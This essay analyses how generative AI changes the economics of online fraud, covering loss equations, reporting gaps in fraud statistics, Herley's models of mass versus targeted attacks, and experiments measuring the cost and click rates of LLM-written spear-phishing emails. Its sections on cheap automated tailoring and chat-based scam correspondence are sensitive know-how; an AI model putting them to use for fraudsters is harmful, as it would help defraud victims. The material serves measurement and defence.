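# Measuring AI-enabled fraud when attackers trade volume for targeting

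## What do incident counts, loss totals and detection rates record?

Online fraud uses email, text messages, phone calls or websites to cheat people and organisations out of money. Security firms, banks, police forces and statistical agencies usually track it by counting attacks or complaints, adding up victims' losses, and measuring the share of attacks that defences caught. These measures suit fraud in which criminals send the same message to as many people as possible. Generative AI, software that writes text and imitates voices and faces, has made it cheaper to write a different message for each target, and a criminal who does that may need far fewer messages to steal the same amount.

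In an invented example, criminals send a bank's customers a million fraudulent emails in one year. Filters catch 98% of them, and 200 of the 20,000 that arrive succeed. Each victim loses $1,000, for a total of $200,000. The next year the criminals send only 100,000 emails, each written for its recipient. Filters again catch 98%, but 200 of the 2,000 that arrive succeed, because a message that fits the recipient fools a larger share of people. The criminals also choose richer customers, who lose $5,000 each, for a total of $1 million. Attacks have fallen by 90% and the detection rate hasn't changed, but losses have grown fivefold. The example leaves open whether AI is pushing real fraud in this direction, and whether people who watch the usual figures would notice.

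### Attempts and incidents

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Official definitions differ in scope. The *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*, by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, includes scam emails, texts and phone calls generally. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), includes only unsolicited messages and calls that are supposedly from a legitimate company and ask for personal, financial or login details. A text from someone pretending to be the recipient's daughter, saying she has lost her phone and needs money, is phishing under the British definition but not under the FBI's.

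Spear-phishing is phishing that uses facts about the recipient or their employer. In business email compromise (BEC), the fraudster impersonates a business contact or takes over the contact's account to redirect a payment, for instance by writing to a customer as its usual supplier and announcing a new bank account. The FBI also counts cases that use phone numbers or video-meeting software as BEC.

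An attempt is one attack message or call directed at one recipient, whether or not it arrives or works. An incident is an event that someone has recorded as an attack or a harm, and what qualifies depends on who keeps the record. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition, counted 853,244 phishing attacks in the last quarter of 2025 in its *Phishing Activity Trends Reports*, using reports from member companies, research partners and the public. Since 2004 the group has tracked unique email lures and unique sites that collect victims' data. A lure sent unchanged to a million people counts as one unique lure, but if the criminals reworded it for every recipient, it would count as a million. The count could therefore rise sharply even if criminals sent no more messages.

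### One attack, from sending to statistics

A fraudster might email the accounts clerk of a building firm, posing as the firm's timber supplier and giving new bank details.

If a criminal drafts a scam email with a commercial chatbot, the provider has a chance to spot the attack before anyone else does by looking for suspicious requests, and it can close the account. The provider generally cannot tell whether the email was sent, and it cannot see criminals who run a model on their own computers.

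Once the criminal sends the email, the building firm's mail filter either blocks it or delivers it. The security company that runs the filter logs the emails it blocks, and totals from such logs are called attack telemetry. They cover only the systems that company protects. The detection rate, which is the share of attempts that a defence catches, is also measured at this stage. The total number of attempts is hard to know, because a fraudulent email that the filter lets through is counted only if somebody later reports it.

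Employers who test their staff with mock phishing emails measure a click rate at about the point where the filter has delivered the email and the clerk believes it. For the fraud to cause a loss, the clerk still has to change the supplier's details and pay the next invoice, and the bank has to let the payment through. Banks measure prevention at that last step in money. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Cyber Crime and Fraud are Now the Most Common Crime*, criminals stole £629.3 million through payment fraud in the UK in the first half of 2025, while banks prevented another £870 million. Banks therefore stopped about 58% of the money at stake. This doesn't mean that a mail filter with a 98% rate does a better job, because the filter's rate is a share of messages rather than pounds, and banks only see frauds that have already fooled someone.

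A building firm that pays a fraudster posing as its supplier may not find out until the real supplier chases its unpaid invoice, perhaps a month later. In investment fraud, where victims may watch fictitious profits grow on a fake trading platform, the delay can be much longer. Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) gives 34,673 reports of investment fraud to the UK's national reporting service in 2025, up 31% on the year before, and attributes part of the rise to when victims realise what has happened. Some of the increase in one year's complaints may therefore come from attacks in an earlier year.

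The firm must then report the fraud, and most victims do not. An official estimate in the Office for Statistics Regulation's review is that victims in England and Wales reported one fraud in seven to the police or Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, in the year to September 2024. American estimates are similar or lower. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for Congress's audit office, cites a 2015 estimate that 15% of fraud victims go to law enforcement, and a study in which about 5% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints.

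If the building firm complains to IC3, the case gets one crime type. FBI analysts review complaints at their discretion, set the type and an adjusted loss, and may revise both later. This case began as a phishing email and ended as BEC, so it will presumably be counted under BEC and left out of the phishing total.

AI involvement is the hardest detail of a fraud to establish. A clerk who receives a well-written email can't tell whether a person or AI wrote it. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related when the information in it refers to AI, so the label depends on what the victim noticed or guessed. It probably also covers some cases in which a fraudster merely advertised a fake AI product. In the UK, the City of London Police, the lead force for fraud, counted 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6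 million. Criminals may well have used AI more, but victims may also have become more likely to suspect it, and the force replaced its reporting service partway through the year.

### The loss equation

The stages up to the loss fit into one line of arithmetic:

L = N(1 − d)sv

The total loss over some period, say a year, is L = N × (1 − d) × s × v. N is the number of attempts, and d is the detection rate, the share of attempts that the defences block. The success rate, s, is the share of delivered attempts that end in a loss, which depends on both whether the recipient falls for the message and whether the bank stops the payment. The average loss per success is v. The invented bank loses 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $200,000 in the first year and 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × $5,000 = $1,000,000 in the second.

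The equation holds by definition and predicts nothing. Its four terms are not independent, because an attacker who spends more effort on each target will usually send fewer messages. Real fraud also mixes mass attacks, which need hardly any extra resources for each additional recipient, and tailored attacks, which need some work or computation for each one. Each kind has its own N, d, s and v, so an average over both may describe neither. The total loss is the sum of the two products.

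v can also mislead because it is a mean, and in fraud the mean can be far from the typical loss. In imposter scams, the fraudster poses as a bank, a business or an official. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, put reported losses from these scams at $3.5 billion in 2025. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that roughly four in five of the million or so complainants had lost nothing and that the median loss among the others was $700. Around 200,000 people therefore lost a total of $3.5 billion, a mean of about $17,500, or 25 times the median. Published averages also do not always estimate v. The FBI's average loss of $20,699 for 2025 is the total loss divided by all complaints, including those with no loss.

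Complaint data also depend on the share r of victims who report and the share a of reports that someone recognises as AI-related. Victims file rN(1 − d)s complaints, of which arN(1 − d)s carry an AI label. Neither count depends on v, so both stay the same if a criminal steals five times as much from each victim. The reported loss does depend on v, and it would equal rL if victims who report had lost as much on average as those who don't, which is a large assumption.

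Some complaints involve no loss, as the imposter figures show, because people also report messages that did not fool them. The number of complaints therefore depends on N. In the table below, which continues the invented example, 15% of victims complain, as do 1% of recipients who saw through the email.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Delivered | 20,000 | 2,000 |
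| Successes | 200 | 200 |
| Complaints from victims | 30 | 30 |
| Complaints from people who lost nothing | 198 | 18 |
| All complaints | 228 | 48 |
| Total loss | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

An agency that counted complaints would record a fall of almost four fifths. If one in ten of the victims who complained in the second year suspected AI, the agency would record three AI-related complaints for 200 thefts.

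Fraud reports to the FTC provide a real, milder case of losses growing while the count stayed flat. The FTC (2025) received reports from 2.6 million consumers in 2024, nearly the same number as in 2023, but reported losses rose by 25% to more than $12.5 billion. The share of reporters who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, so the number of people reporting a loss rose by about 40% and their average loss fell by about a tenth. Losses therefore grew because more frauds succeeded, not because each one took more money, unless the change was in who chose to report.

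### Telemetry, complaints and surveys

Telemetry is machine-recorded data on attempts, most of which fail. Complaint data cover what people choose to report to an authority. Victim surveys sample the population, so they also include people who never told anyone.

Fraud reports fall far short of survey estimates. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated from its household survey that there were 4.5 million frauds against people in England and Wales in the year to June 2026. Over the same period, the national service received 348,944 reports directly. Businesses can also report to the service, but the survey leaves them out, so the gap for individuals is if anything wider than these figures suggest.

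Complaint totals also change with how reports are collected. Fraud reports from UK Finance, the banking trade body, rose by 79% in that year to about a million, which the ONS attributed mainly to closer engagement with the body's members. The July 2026 release of ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) contained no recorded fraud figures because the City of London Police was still moving to its new system, though the survey estimate appeared as usual. In the United States, Bagdoyan found no common federal definition of a scam and no single government estimate of how many there are. The agencies' totals can't simply be added together, because the FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including the FBI's complaint centre, as the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) explains.

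Surveys avoid most of these problems, and the ONS prefers its own for long-term trends in fraud. For tailored attacks, though, a household survey has serious limitations. It excludes businesses, and hence most BEC. It is slow, since interviews up to June 2026 covered frauds as far back as July 2024. The frauds it finds are also mostly small. Of the 4.2 million that the ONS estimated for the year to March 2025, about 3 million involved a loss. In 70% of those the victim lost less than £250, and in 1% £10,000 or more. That 1% is some 30,000 cases among roughly 49 million adults, or about six in every 10,000, so even a large sample would contain only a handful, and a doubling could easily be mistaken for noise. In 79% of the frauds the offender and victim had no contact, which suggests that the survey total depends much more on the misuse of card and account details than on how well offenders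 write emails.

### Why counts are popular

Counts are popular for decent practical reasons. A mail filter produces them as it works, with almost no extra work for its operators. They are available at once, whereas a loss may take months to come to light and an analyst may then revise it. Counts in the same units are also easy to compare from quarter to quarter. The APWG, for example, reported that phishing attacks fell by 4% in the last quarter of 2025, while wire-transfer BEC attacks rose by 136%. The ONS has doubts about police records as a guide to trends, but it accepts that they give early notice of emerging ones.

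Estimating v, by contrast, requires finding victims and asking them what they lost, which not every agency does. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Bagdoyan's office that it had received 3,210 complaints in 2023 about possible scams on payment apps. It had no estimate of the losses because its complaint form does not require people to state how much they lost.

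## When does an attacker tailor an attack instead of sending it to everyone?

An attacker chooses N in the loss equation, and also affects s and v by choosing whom to write to and how carefully. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out much of the economics of these choices in the early 2010s, long before language models could write a convincing email. He wanted to explain why so few internet users came to harm even though many neglected basic precautions, and he concluded that most people aren't worth much effort to a criminal.

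### Reach against value

Herley calls mass attacks scalable because, once the equipment is in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, 2010, reporting on one of his talks). The cost of a tailored attack, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of targets. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and Florêncio, gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into the owner's bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

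In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley compares a mass attacker and a tailored attacker who spend the same amount. He calculates each one's revenue as in the loss equation, but without a separate term for blocked messages. In one example, a spam campaign of 350 million emails earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800, which would pay for an hour's work at the minimum wage on each of 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people, so the tailored attacker has to earn about 900,000 times as much from each person to match the spammer's revenue.

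A higher success rate can make up for some of the extra time that tailoring takes. In a phishing experiment that Herley cites, adding personal details raised the success rate from 16% to 72%, a factor of 4.5. Real spam succeeds far less often than the generic emails in that experiment (about eight times in 100 million for one pharmacy campaign), so tailoring might improve on spam's success rate by a much larger factor. Herley still thinks it is a mistake to compete on success rate alone. Mass attackers steal so many passwords and hijack so many computers that they drive down the price of both, while an hour of the tailored attacker's time costs as much as before.

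Tailoring an attack takes extra time, so the attacker needs victims who are worth much more than average. That requires value to be concentrated in a few people whom the attacker can identify. Wealth is concentrated enough to meet the first condition. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* gives the share of Americans with above-average wealth as less than 2%, and the rest are of little interest to this attacker. A building firm's accounts clerk meets both conditions, because the clerk can pay a large invoice and the firm's website may well give the clerk's name and job.

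### Finding people who will pay

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls a target viable only if the person would fall for the attack and the criminal could make more money from it than the attack cost. A rich person may therefore not be a viable target. An attacker can't see viability directly and has to guess it from clues such as an address or occupation.

Herley treats the guess like a medical test. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people whom the attacker picks out. The false positive rate, fp, is the share of everyone else whom the attacker picks by mistake. Suppose that a share d of the population is viable and that the attacker needs at least a share T of attacks to succeed. (This d is Herley's symbol for the density of viable victims and has nothing to do with the detection rate in the loss equation.) When viable people are rare, the attacker hits about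 d × tp of them for every fp mistakes, and that ratio has to be at least T. Rearranged:

tp / fp ≥ T / d

In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 has to succeed, so T/d is 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500. The attacker needs clues that are 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. A population of a million would contain 100 viable people, and an attacker who found half of them could wrongly target only about 950 of the 999,900 others. For comparison, Herley's figures for mammograms give a ratio of about 14.5, after decades of research and millions of cases.

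As viable victims get rarer, the number an attacker can profitably target falls faster than the number who exist. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), considers an attacker who gains nine times as much from a success as he loses from a failure. This attacker profits most by attacking 82% of viable people when one person in ten is viable, but only 34% when one in 100 is, because attacking more of them would mean too many failed attacks on other people. The tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims about 24-fold, and at lower densities a tenfold fall can cut it a thousandfold.

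Criminals with little money also risk running out before they succeed. An attacker who has $10,000, spends $20 per target, and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 60% chance of going broke before finding a single victim, even if a success would bring in $20,000. After 500 failures, the attacker can't tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. Better clues about whom to target would help, but attackers learn which clues work by studying many past victims, and a fraud that rarely succeeds doesn't produce many.

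### Why scam emails are so obvious

Herley used this reasoning to explain why scam emails tell stories about stolen millions in West Africa. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. The senders could as easily have named a country less associated with fraud, since by 2011 a search engine was already suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to anyone who typed in "Nigeria". But the first email costs almost nothing to send, while every reply starts a long correspondence that the scammer has to conduct by hand. People who reply but later get suspicious and drop out cost the scammer money and bring in none, and an absurd story puts most of them off before they reply.

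A less believable scam email can make more profit. In an invented example, a plausible email brings 10,000 replies, and 100 of those people eventually pay $1,500 each. An absurd version brings 500 replies and 50 payers. If each correspondence takes $20 of labour, the plausible email earns $150,000 and costs $200,000, while the absurd one earns $75,000 and costs $10,000. Herley's explanation is that scammers write absurd emails to put off people who won't pay. This fits what scammers write, but he inferred the motive and did not test it, for instance by comparing what two wordings earned.

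Language models change this calculation because they can correspond with the people who reply. In *LLMs and Phishing* (2023), Bruce Schneier, who writes on security, and Barath Raghavan argued that the labour of persuading people, not the number who replied, had always limited these scams, and that one scammer with a laptop could now run hundreds or thousands of conversations in parallel. If AI cuts the cost of each correspondence in the example from $20 to 20 cents, the plausible email makes $148,000 and the absurd one $74,900, so the scammer should switch to the plausible one. The pool of victims then grows to include people who would never have answered the absurd email.

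The trade publication Dark Reading pointed out that if mistakes in a scam email filter out people who won't fall for it, better prose may not help the scammer. That is true if the scammer uses AI only to polish the first email, because he then gets more useless replies to answer by hand. AI helps him when it answers the replies too. Cheap replies would also weaken Herley's proposed defence of wasting scammers' time with decoys. A thousand decoys cost the scammer $20,000 at the old price and $200 at the new one.

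*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on where the labour goes, drawing on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations. Workers in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking, befriend or court people online for weeks before steering them into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. They had to find out a person's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and managers then decided whether to continue. These questions serve as a filter, as the absurd email does in Herley's account, and the findings support Schneier and Raghavan on what limits the trade. In a week-long trial with 22 participants, people also did what an AI agent asked more often than what human operators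 asked. Automating the chat would not change the last stage, though, because senior staff take over to extract the money.

### The break-even point

A tailored attempt that costs c and succeeds with probability s brings in s × v on average. It pays when sv > c, or

v > c / s

c is the cost per delivered message, so it doubles if filters block half of the messages. Strictly, v should be what the criminal keeps, which is less than the victim's loss if a money launderer takes a cut. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses the same condition in its model of attack and defence, where the expected payoff is the chance of success times the value at stake, minus the cost.

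In an invented example, a message costs $5 to research and write and succeeds 0.5% of the time, so it is worth sending only to people who would lose at least $5 / 0.005 = $1,000. If AI cuts the cost to five cents, that threshold drops to $10, and if the success rate also rises to 2%, it drops to $2.50. The cost doesn't need to fall by 99% for the threshold to drop sharply. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) estimates that automating the whole process saves more than 95% of the cost, which would bring $5 below 25 cents and the threshold below $50 at the original success rate.

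The number of additional people who become worth attacking depends on how the amounts criminals could take are distributed across the population. Suppose that, in a population of a million, criminals could take $3,000 each from 10,000 people, $200 each from 190,000 and $40 each from the other 800,000. If a tailored message is worth sending only when the potential loss is at least $1,000, only the first 10,000 people are worth targeting, but if that minimum falls to $10, everyone is. Writing to the richest 10,000 at $5 each costs $50,000, the same as writing to all million at five cents each. The new targets have less to take, so if criminals write to everyone, the average loss per victim of a tailored attack falls from $3,000 to $100.

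Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of the argument in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, which covers software attacks as well as fraud. Attackers used to choose between tailoring attacks to a few valuable targets and sending something generic to many. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to let them do both. They add that an attack has a fixed cost, which the attacker has to recover from all its victims together. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than breaking into one with ten million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left small programs alone. The same should hold for a scam that would work only on the customers of one small pension provider. In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected falling prices to change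 that.

### Would cheaper tailoring mean fewer attacks?

Under the break-even condition, a tailored message is worth sending to more people, and mass mail that was profitable before remains profitable. The condition gives criminals no reason to send less, so Heiding and colleagues expect both the quality and the quantity of phishing to rise. Criminals will trade volume for targeting only if both draw on the same scarce resource.

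Before AI, a gang sends the invented population ten million mass emails a year. Filters block 98%, and 0.1% of the 200,000 that arrive succeed. The 200 victims are a random sample of the population and lose $100 each on average. The gang also sends the richest 10,000 people tailored messages, which cost it $5 each. All of these arrive and 0.5% succeed, so 50 people lose $3,000 each. The total loss is $170,000. Then the cost of tailoring falls to five cents a message, while the success rate stays the same and each person gets at most one tailored message a year.

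If nothing else limits the gang, it continues its mass mailing and also sends tailored messages to all million people. Attempts rise by about 10%. The gang now defrauds 5,000 people with tailored messages instead of 50, and the total loss triples. The average loss per victim drops from $680 to $100, since most of the new victims have little to lose.

In the second case, filters also start to block every message from any gang that sends more than 200,000 a year. The gang gives up mass mail and writes only to the 200,000 people who are worth most. Attempts fall by 98% and the total loss doubles. Herley observes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss and alerts both defenders and rival criminals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that more attempts give defenders more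 chances to discover attackers and trace their equipment. He thought that AI which chose targets more intelligently "could actually decrease the scale of attacks". He was discussing malicious software that would choose its own victims, so the argument applies to fraud only by analogy.

The third limit is getting the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves use money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a route that nobody can reverse. Many mules don't know they are part of a fraud. According to Herley, a mule can handle one or two payments before the transactions start to bounce, and theft from bank accounts is limited by the supply of mules, not of passwords. As evidence, he notes that stolen bank logins were selling for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Suppose the gang's mules can handle 250 thefts a year,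 as many as it was already committing. Cheaper messages then let the gang rob richer victims, but not more of them. It takes its 50 victims from the richest group and finds the other 200 by writing to 40,000 of the people who would lose $200. It stops sending mass mail, because each of those thefts would use mule capacity to steal only $100.

| | Before AI | No other limit | Filters punish bulk sending | Cashing out is the limit |
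|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,010,000 | 11,000,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Successes | 250 | 5,200 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Average loss per victim | $680 | $100 | $340 | $760 |
| Total loss | $170,000 | $520,000 | $340,000 | $190,000 |

The total loss rises in all three cases, whether attempts go up or down, but it rises least where attempts fall most. Only the last column shows the popular picture of fewer but costlier frauds, and losses barely grow there. In the filter case the average loss falls because the gang was already writing to the richest people by hand. For a gang that had sent only mass mail, the average would have risen from $100 to $340. With a stricter filter that limited the gang to 20,000 messages, it would have 100 victims losing $1,600 each on average, and the total would fall to $160,000.

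The cashing-out column would also change if mules could move only a certain amount of money instead of a certain number of payments. If that amount were $170,000, the total loss couldn't grow, and the gang would reach the limit with 30,000 messages and 150 victims.

### Which limits apply

Herley's evidence on mules is more than ten years old and concerns thieves who empty other people's accounts. The supply of mules may not limit scams that persuade victims to send cryptocurrency, since no bank can reverse the payment. Gressel and colleagues cite a figure of more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency that passed through scam-linked accounts in four years, which doesn't suggest a serious shortage of ways to move money.

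Cashing out still seems to be a nuisance for smaller criminals. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied early AI use in more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels. They describe the dull work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. They found early adoption of AI mainly in schemes that already ran at large scale and low profit, including bot farming and writing approach emails, and concluded that AI was intensifying existing ways of working. This counts against the idea that criminals are swapping volume for targeting, but the study covers the forum underground and leaves out serious organised crime, which includes the romance-baiting compounds.

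The three cases also keep the number of criminals fixed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expects AI to enlarge the pool of attackers by removing the need for technical knowledge. A larger pool may send more attacks in total even if each attacker sends fewer. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year and comparing the result with a world in which attackers got no real help from AI. Amateur phishing and business email compromise, which they treat as one scenario, had one of the two largest increases in volume. However, attempts per attacker was not the biggest source of added harm in any of the nine scenarios, partly because attackers risked drawing police attention and lacked infrastructure.

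The phishing estimates are weak grounds for a forecast because they came from language models playing the part of experts, and neither of the two benchmarks behind them tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues asked human experts as well in only one scenario, about ransomware, and there the models' estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative.

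There is a further reason why AI might make volume more attractive. When a criminal sends the same email a million times, a filter that recognises one copy will probably catch them all, so the millionth copy adds little. A million different messages are closer to a million separate chances. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what it would take to withstand such attacks. If each of n defences fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past them all is

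L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

which is roughly N × pⁿ when the result is small. The number of attempts enters as a multiplier and the number of defences as a power, so a few more defences can offset a great many more attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance that any of five attacks succeeds at about 0.1%. By the same formula, about 17 more defences of that quality would hold it there against five million attacks.

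Company networks can have dozens of such layers. A fraudulent invoice has to get past a mail filter, a clerk, perhaps a colleague who approves the payment, and a bank. These checks are not independent either, since a clerk who believes the email will probably vouch for the payment when the bank asks. Extra checks still make fraud less profitable. If firms and banks together stopped nine out of ten of the frauds that now succeed, s would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the amount an attacker would need to take from each victim to cover the cost of five-cent messages would rise from $10 back to $100. In the invented population, 800,000 people would no longer be worth writing to.

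## How much cheaper and better has AI made tailored attacks?

Under the break-even condition, AI makes more people worth attacking if it makes tailored emails cheaper or more convincing. Researchers broadly agree that a tailored email now costs a few cents, but they disagree about how convincing these emails are. In experiments, people clicked on AI-tailored emails about two to five times as often as on generic ones, but nobody has measured how many of those clicks would have led to theft.

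### What one email costs

Julian Hazell made an early estimate of the cost in *Spear phishing with large language models* (2023). Hazell used language models and facts from Wikipedia to write emails addressed to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, at a few cents per email. Hazell did not send the emails, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone would fall for them.

Two later teams automated the whole process, from researching targets to writing the emails, and did send them. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) put the cost of 4,010 emails at about $120, or three cents each. Web searches cost $20, and the rest is the estimated cost of renting a graphics processor for 50 hours. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) paid about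 four cents an email for the AI models. They add a cent an email for internet domains to send from, because spam filters block a domain that sends too many.

Both teams also timed people doing the job by hand. Czybik and colleagues gave a senior security researcher five minutes to read about each recipient and two minutes to write. Two members of Heiding's team tried to find out as much as the software had, which took about 34 minutes per recipient, but they timed only four cases. Heiding and colleagues value labour at an average American wage of $34.55 an hour and a global average of $2.25. Seven minutes cost $4.03 at the American wage and 26 cents at the global one. A three-cent email therefore saves more than 99% of the cost at the American wage, but only 89% at the global average.

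These figures leave out the cost of building the software, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at about $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's work. A criminal has to earn that back before making a profit.

### A test on 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment as part of the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. They searched the web for the email addresses of its 7,741 employees and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. A security researcher manually wrote emails to 100 of these people, chosen at random. AI models wrote a short profile of each of the other 3,910. The team randomly chose 600 of them to receive a generic email, and the models wrote a tailored email to each of the remaining 3,310, posing, for example, as a conference organiser.

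The team randomly sent each of the 3,731 employees without any public information one of two generic emails. A person wrote one, about resetting a password, and AI wrote the other, which invited staff to take part in a survey.

Recipients clicked on 24.2% of the 99 hand-tailored emails that arrived, 10.0% of the AI-tailored ones, 4.1% of the handwritten generic ones and 3.7% of the AI-written generic ones. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate.

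That overstates the gain. About 85% of the generic emails went to people without public information, who clicked on 3.6% of them. People with public information clicked on 5.9% of theirs, so they were easier to fool to begin with. For a fair comparison, the table below includes only people with public information. It shows clicks as a share of emails delivered, so the AI-tailored rate is 10.4% instead of the published 10.0%, which is a share of emails sent.

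| Length of AI-written profile | Clicks on AI-tailored emails | Clicks on generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |

On this basis, AI tailoring made people 1.8 times as likely to click, and tailoring by hand made them about four times as likely. A criminal could therefore get the same number of clicks with 44% fewer emails by using AI, or 76% fewer by writing each one by hand. Both reductions are well below the 90% fall in the example of the bank's customers.

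Some of the gain may come from the emails' topics rather than the personal details. The tailored emails were mostly about conferences, seminars and research collaborations, while one of the generic ones resembled the password emails that staff had seen in earlier training. The university also required the researchers to announce the exercise beforehand, and its spam filter let every email through by arrangement. Czybik and colleagues expect that people would click more without the warning. That would presumably raise all four click rates, and it could raise or lower the ratios between them.

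### When personal details help

AI tailoring hardly worked on the people with the longest profiles, who clicked on 6.3% of the tailored emails and 5.5% of the generic ones. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, which made the emails vaguer. Their measurements only partly support this. The long profiles kept less of the original wording than the short ones, but the emails then reused almost the same share of each profile's words, 17% against 18%. Another possibility is that the people with the most information online are senior academics, who get so many dubious conference invitations that they ignore them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, the result may not apply to company directors, who get different kinds of email.

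*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more details make an email more convincing. The researchers asked 180 American workers for their employer, name, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails at four levels of detail. At the lowest level, the model had only the employer, and at the highest it had all the details. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

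The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest. It was about 36% at both levels in between, too close to the lowest level to rule out chance. Emails that mentioned the coworker had the highest share, at 47.3%, but the researchers did not assign this feature at random. A third of people said they would open a link in an email they knew to be fake, so the percentages are useless as forecasts of real clicks. Comparing the levels is more informative because the same people judged emails at every level.

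Personal details could also backfire. When participants explained their ratings, a third of their remarks about these details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant got an email about lesson plans, which weren't part of their job. Others said a real request would have come by phone or through a chat program. The recipients in this study had supplied the facts, but a criminal has to find them and may get them wrong. Heiding and colleagues' software had each person's university and field of study and still profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases.

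Tailoring also seems to affect what people do with emails that don't fool them. Among participants who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest. Across all answers, it fell from about 25% to 16%. If people behave this way at work, a company that relies on staff reports would hear about a smaller share of tailored attacks than of generic ones.

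### What an extra click costs

At the published click rates, AI tailoring raises the share of people who click from about 4% to about 10%, or about six extra clicks per 100 emails. A hundred tailored emails cost $3, so each extra click costs about 50 cents. The fairer comparison gives 4.5 extra clicks per 100 emails, at 66 cents each. The table compares these costs with the cost of seven minutes' work by hand at the two wages.

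| Kind of email | Cost per email | Clicks per 1,000 delivered | Cost per extra click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Almost nothing | 59 | – |
| Tailored by AI | $0.03 | 104 | $0.66 |
| Tailored by hand, global average wage | $0.26 | 242 | $1.43 |
| Tailored by hand, American average wage | $4.03 | 242 | $22 |

AI is the cheapest way to get extra clicks, but tailoring by hand can still be worthwhile. Replacing AI-tailored emails with handwritten ones gets an attacker another 138 clicks per 1,000 emails, at about $29 per extra click with American wages or $1.70 at the global wage. An attacker who expects to make more than that from a click still does better writing by hand, so AI at this level of quality mainly extends tailoring to targets who were not worth the effort before. These estimates are rough because they rely on only 99 handwritten emails, whose true click rate could easily be anywhere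 from 17% to 34%.

AI could probably write much better emails now. Czybik and colleagues used small open models on their own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid a provider's attention. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than those models did, and commercial models have improved a great deal since. If AI emails matched the 24.2% click rate at the same price, an extra click would cost 16 cents, and tailoring by hand would make sense only for unusually difficult targets.

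### Why another experiment found 54%

Heiding and colleagues divided 101 volunteers at random into four groups and sent each person one email. The click rate was 12% for the control group, which got a generic email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected. The checking took 2 minutes 41 seconds per email and did not measurably raise the click rate.

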